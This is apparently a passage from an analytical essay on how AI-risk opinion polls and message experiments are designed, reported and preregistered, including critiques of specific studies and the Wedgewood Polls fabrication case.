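| Battiston and colleagues | Several universities; funding from the Province of Bolzano | Cint | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown | No |
| Johanna | University of Oxford; Lightspeed Grants | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Yes | On request | No, a dissertation |
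| Kestin and Soares | Harvard and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Lecture audience | No | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Unknown; on arXiv |
| FrameWorks Institute | FrameWorks and partners | Dynata, opt-in | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Seismic Foundation and partners | Five panel providers | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Preprint |
| AIPI, June 2026 | AIPI | Cint Exchange | No | Unknown | Toplines | Unknown | Unknown |
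| Engagious | Client unknown | Focus groups | No | Unknown | Unknown | No | Unknown |

Universities don't always follow better research practices than campaigners. FrameWorks, a nonprofit, used a control group and published its questions, while the Harvard survey had no control group. AI Impacts posted every respondent's answers to its informal survey for others to analyse, which few of the larger studies clearly did.

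FrameWorks Institute says that it ran three survey experiments with 7,867 adults in total between July 2022 and March 2023. It also says that group discussions in August 2023 helped it choose which messages to test in those experiments. These statements contradict each other, probably because one of the dates is a mistake. Without a dated plan, readers can't tell which messages the researchers chose before seeing which results.

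FrameWorks' rule for removing careless respondents is another choice worth setting in advance. It dropped anyone who finished in less than a third of the median time. People in the message groups had to spend at least 30 seconds on a text, while the control group went straight to the questions. Suppose the cut-off was two minutes for everyone. Someone who rushed through the questions in 100 seconds would be dropped from the control group, but the same person in a message group would take at least 130 seconds and stay. The message groups would then contain more careless people, which could hide a real effect.

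### Headlines about extinction and concern about present harms

Some critics argue that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered this as the "distraction hypothesis" and tested it in their three headline experiments, which ran between February and June 2024. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines to read like the New York Times.

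If the critics were right, people who read about extinction should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the difference each time the researchers measured it on a comparable scale. A P-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted P-value is stricter because many tests will produce some differences by luck.

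| Rating of immediate harms | First result | Adjusted P | Repeat in Study 3 | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18, Study 1 | below 0.01 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact if they occurred (1–10) | −0.42, Study 2 | 0.051 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36, Study 2 | 0.37 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The drop of 0.42 is what the critics predicted. Before adjustment, its P-value was below 0.01, so a researcher who had stopped after Study 2 and reported only that figure could have claimed that talk of extinction distracts people. In Study 3, with 4,800 new participants, the drop disappeared. The other two effects also shrank when the researchers repeated the test.

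By contrast, the headlines' effect on how capable people thought AI was of causing existential harm held up reasonably well. It was 0.28 in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3 on the same five-point scale. On a ten-point version in Study 3, it was 0.31 but no longer significant after adjustment.

The adjustment mattered because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. If none of the effects were real, chance would still produce three or four significant results on average. Preregistering that many hypotheses offers little protection by itself, since almost any finding will match one of them. The adjusted P-values and the repeat experiment provided most of the protection.

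Hoes and Gilardi let people rate each danger separately, and in Study 1 the headlines about extinction raised the ratings of both kinds of risk. The Seismic test could not have produced this finding, because MaxDiff scores are relative, so concern about extinction and concern about jobs can't both rise.

The title's claim that such narratives "do not distract" is still a little too strong. The Study 3 result for impact has a margin of error of roughly 0.3, so a fall of up to about 0.2 remains possible. The average of the two impact results is −0.16, which is tiny on a ten-point scale but in the direction the critics predict. Participants also answered immediately after reading. The critics are also worried partly about legislators and journalists, who have limited time. Unlike a survey respondent, who can give every danger a high rating, a committee that spends the spring on extinction has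 less time for biased hiring software.

After Study 1, the researchers realised that asking what AI was "capable of" might mix up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be. They measured likelihood and impact separately in Study 2, added capability in Study 3, and documented the changes in the new plans. A sponsor that improved its question between polls could also document the change, so that readers wouldn't mistake the effect of new wording for a change in opinion.

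### A politician's warning about jobs

The experiment by Battiston and colleagues is directly relevant to Seismic's advice to mobilise people with messages about jobs. It is preregistered, but is a discussion paper that hasn't gone through peer review. In October and November 2024, the researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They randomly assigned participants to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician, or to a control group that read no statement. The pessimistic politician warned of fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers.

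In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. These are substantial effects for a three-paragraph text.

The statements had a different effect on willingness to sign a petition. The researchers offered three petitions on Change.org, and 45% of the control group said they would sign one. The pessimistic statement made no significant difference, while the optimistic statement lowered willingness by 3 points and the balanced one by 3.5. So a warning about jobs led more people to want action from politicians without making them more willing to act themselves, a difference that MaxDiff rankings can't show.

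Across all groups, about 43% said they would sign, but only around 3% of the sample did so on the website. The gap may be partly because the survey company made the researchers put the link at the very end. Still, a sponsor that reports how many people "would sign" should expect far fewer signatures.

About two months later, the researchers found no remaining differences in policy preferences between the groups. But only 2,991 people took the follow-up survey. With roughly 750 in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about five points, so an effect of two or three points could have persisted undetected.

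The subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, claims more than these results support. Only the optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign, so the study doesn't show that warnings backfire. The evidence for the optimistic statement's effect is also fairly weak, because its p-value rises from 0.017 to 0.051 under a simple correction for comparing three statements with the control group. The balanced statement's effect survives the correction.

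The control group has 3,304 people and the others have between 2,650 and 2,773. If everyone had the same chance of entering each group, luck would almost never produce that gap. The researchers may have planned a larger control group, or people in the other groups may have quit because they had to answer questions about a statement correctly before they could continue. If a sixth or more of them quit, those who remained were no longer a random group. The people who quit were probably less interested in politics, and losing them could have inflated the apparent demand for intervention.

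The researchers also added about 30 fake signatures to each petition in each country so that participants wouldn't fear being identified. A university ethics committee approved the survey. The reason was considerate, but the signatures were still fake, and an advocacy group that padded its petitions this way would face justified criticism.

Two other academic experiments test questions that sponsors have mostly left unexamined. One, in the 2026 paper *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, had 993 participants, some of whom read that unrestricted AI tools could erode quantitative skills. The information shifted beliefs by 0.43 standard deviations, enough to turn the average view from positive to negative. It had virtually no effect on demand for the tools, but it raised support for collective restrictions. A campaign seeking such restrictions would have wrongly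 rejected the message if it had measured only demand.

The other study tests arguments in AI's favour, on which sponsors have published little. In a preregistered experiment reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies to adopt AI. This suggests that opponents of regulation have effective arguments, even if the weak script that Engagious tested failed.

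### Where academic studies fall short

University researchers often buy their respondents from the same suppliers that campaigners use. Battiston and colleagues used Cint, as AIPI does, and call their samples representative because the samples matched the population on age, gender and region. They acknowledge that the samples lean slightly young and left-wing. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their Prolific samples on ideology and gender, but that doesn't make the samples a cross-section of the public either.

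Academic results also arrive late. Hoes and Gilardi began their last experiment in June 2024 and published in April 2025. Battiston and colleagues released a discussion paper sixteen months after their main fieldwork ended. By the time a study comes out, a campaign may be fighting over another bill, and the public may have seen new AI systems and accidents. Research outside universities can be slow too. FrameWorks finished its last interviews in August 2024 and published its methods in May 2026.

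Researchers can publish open data quickly. Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, built a system that surveys Americans about AI development every day and automatically publishes their anonymised answers (Jones 2024). By the end of May 2026 it had collected 8,551 responses over 766 days, or about 11 a day. One day's figure therefore means little, but anyone can combine the days and check the trend.

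The more serious fault is that academics also leave results unpublished. *Publication bias in the social sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) followed 221 studies selected competitively by a programme that runs survey experiments for researchers, so it could track the studies that never appeared. Strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results, and 60 points more likely to be written up at all. Much of the loss therefore happened before any journal could reject a paper. For the same reason, published studies of AI messages probably overrepresent successes, even if no sponsor hides anything.

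Preregistration alone may not fix selective reporting. In a 2024 study of 15,992 test results from economics experiments, Abel Brodeur, Nikolai Cook and two colleagues looked for signs that researchers had hunted for significant findings. Preregistered studies showed about as many signs as the others. Studies with a complete analysis plan showed significantly fewer, so the detail of the plan seems to matter more than registering. Plans weren't assigned at random, however, and researchers who write complete ones may be more careful anyway.

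Some journals go further and review the plan before the researchers collect data, then promise to publish the results whatever they are. In psychology, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) found that 44% of these registered reports supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Researchers may choose this format for ideas they already doubt, which would explain part of the difference. But it is hard to believe that 96% of the first hypotheses tested in ordinary papers are correct.

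### Why sponsors rarely publish a plan

A campaign has sensible reasons to avoid academic procedures. If the vote is in two weeks, it can't wait for peer review. Preregistering a test publicly could show opponents which arguments the campaign is considering. The campaign may also only want a message that is probably better than its current one, so a result too weak for a journal can still be useful.

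These are good arguments against peer review and against revealing messages early, but much weaker ones against a dated plan, especially when the sponsor intends to publish the result. The registry that holds *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* has a hidden field for details of the treatment, so a researcher can commit to a design without making the text public.

Cost isn't much of an obstacle to preregistration either. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, asked for $52,750 to run message experiments in its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. The budget included $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 participants and $36,825 for six months of a lead researcher's salary. At that salary, a day spent writing a preregistration plan costs roughly $280.

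For the invented leaflet, the plan could say:

> We will show the leaflet to a randomly chosen half of 3,200 adults. The main result will be the difference in support for a shutdown law between the two halves. We will exclude only people who fail an attention check before the leaflet. We will publish the result by 1 March, whatever it is.

A pollster who isn't running an experiment could preregister the question that will lead the press release. Preregistration would not stop a sponsor from running several tests and publishing only the best, unless the sponsor registered them all or said how many it had run.

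Social Change Lab did preregister a test. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, describes the randomised trial, which measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act on different AI harms in March 2026. The sample was about twice the size the proposal had budgeted for. This matters because the proposal had eight conditions, and with 200 people in each, even a well-planned experiment would reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more.

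### Disclosure codes and a pollster with no data

For ordinary polls, disclosure is a more realistic demand than peer review. Member organisations of AAPOR's Transparency Initiative promise to routinely disclose who paid for a survey, the exact questions, where the respondents came from, the interview dates and how the pollster weighted the answers. Membership is voluntary and doesn't certify quality, because a member could ask a leading question of a poor sample and still meet its obligations by describing both accurately.

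Disclosure still helps because it lets outsiders find the faults. Under disclosure rules, the Chamber of Commerce's memo on SB 1047 would have named its client and explained how Bold Decision recruited its respondents. But a disclosure form does not verify that the interviews took place.

On 20 October 2026, the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had fabricated survey data, stating that it had no "real data behind the vast majority of our releases". It had released its first poll in June, of a Senate primary in Louisiana, and more election polls through the autumn. Major poll aggregators, including the New York Times, used its numbers.

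The false figures also reached people who never looked at an aggregator. Innovating for the Public Good had been collecting answers from seven AI and search services to voters' questions about 63 election contests. It reported in *Fake Polls, Misleading AI Answers* (2026) that Wedgewood's figures appeared in 869 of the answers, covering 15 of the contests. Most of those answers cited aggregators' tables, and none cited Wedgewood's own website.

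Wedgewood claimed to poll elections, and there is no evidence that anyone has invented an AI risk poll. But an invented issue poll would be harder to catch, because there is no vote to check it against. Anyone can make up a plausible table of percentages. Individual responses from a thousand people are harder to fake, because each person's age, votes and opinions must fit together as a real person's do, although a forger with a good AI model could try.

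Publishing anonymised answers would let outsiders attempt that check on AIPI, Blue Rose Research or a university team. Outsiders could also recalculate the weights, look for careless respondents and test subgroups that the press release left out. Sponsors would have to remove details that could identify people, such as a postcode combined with an exact age. The aggregator FiftyPlusOne received Wedgewood's raw data on 15 October and investigated it. Wedgewood confessed five days later, when its headline results had been circulating for four months.
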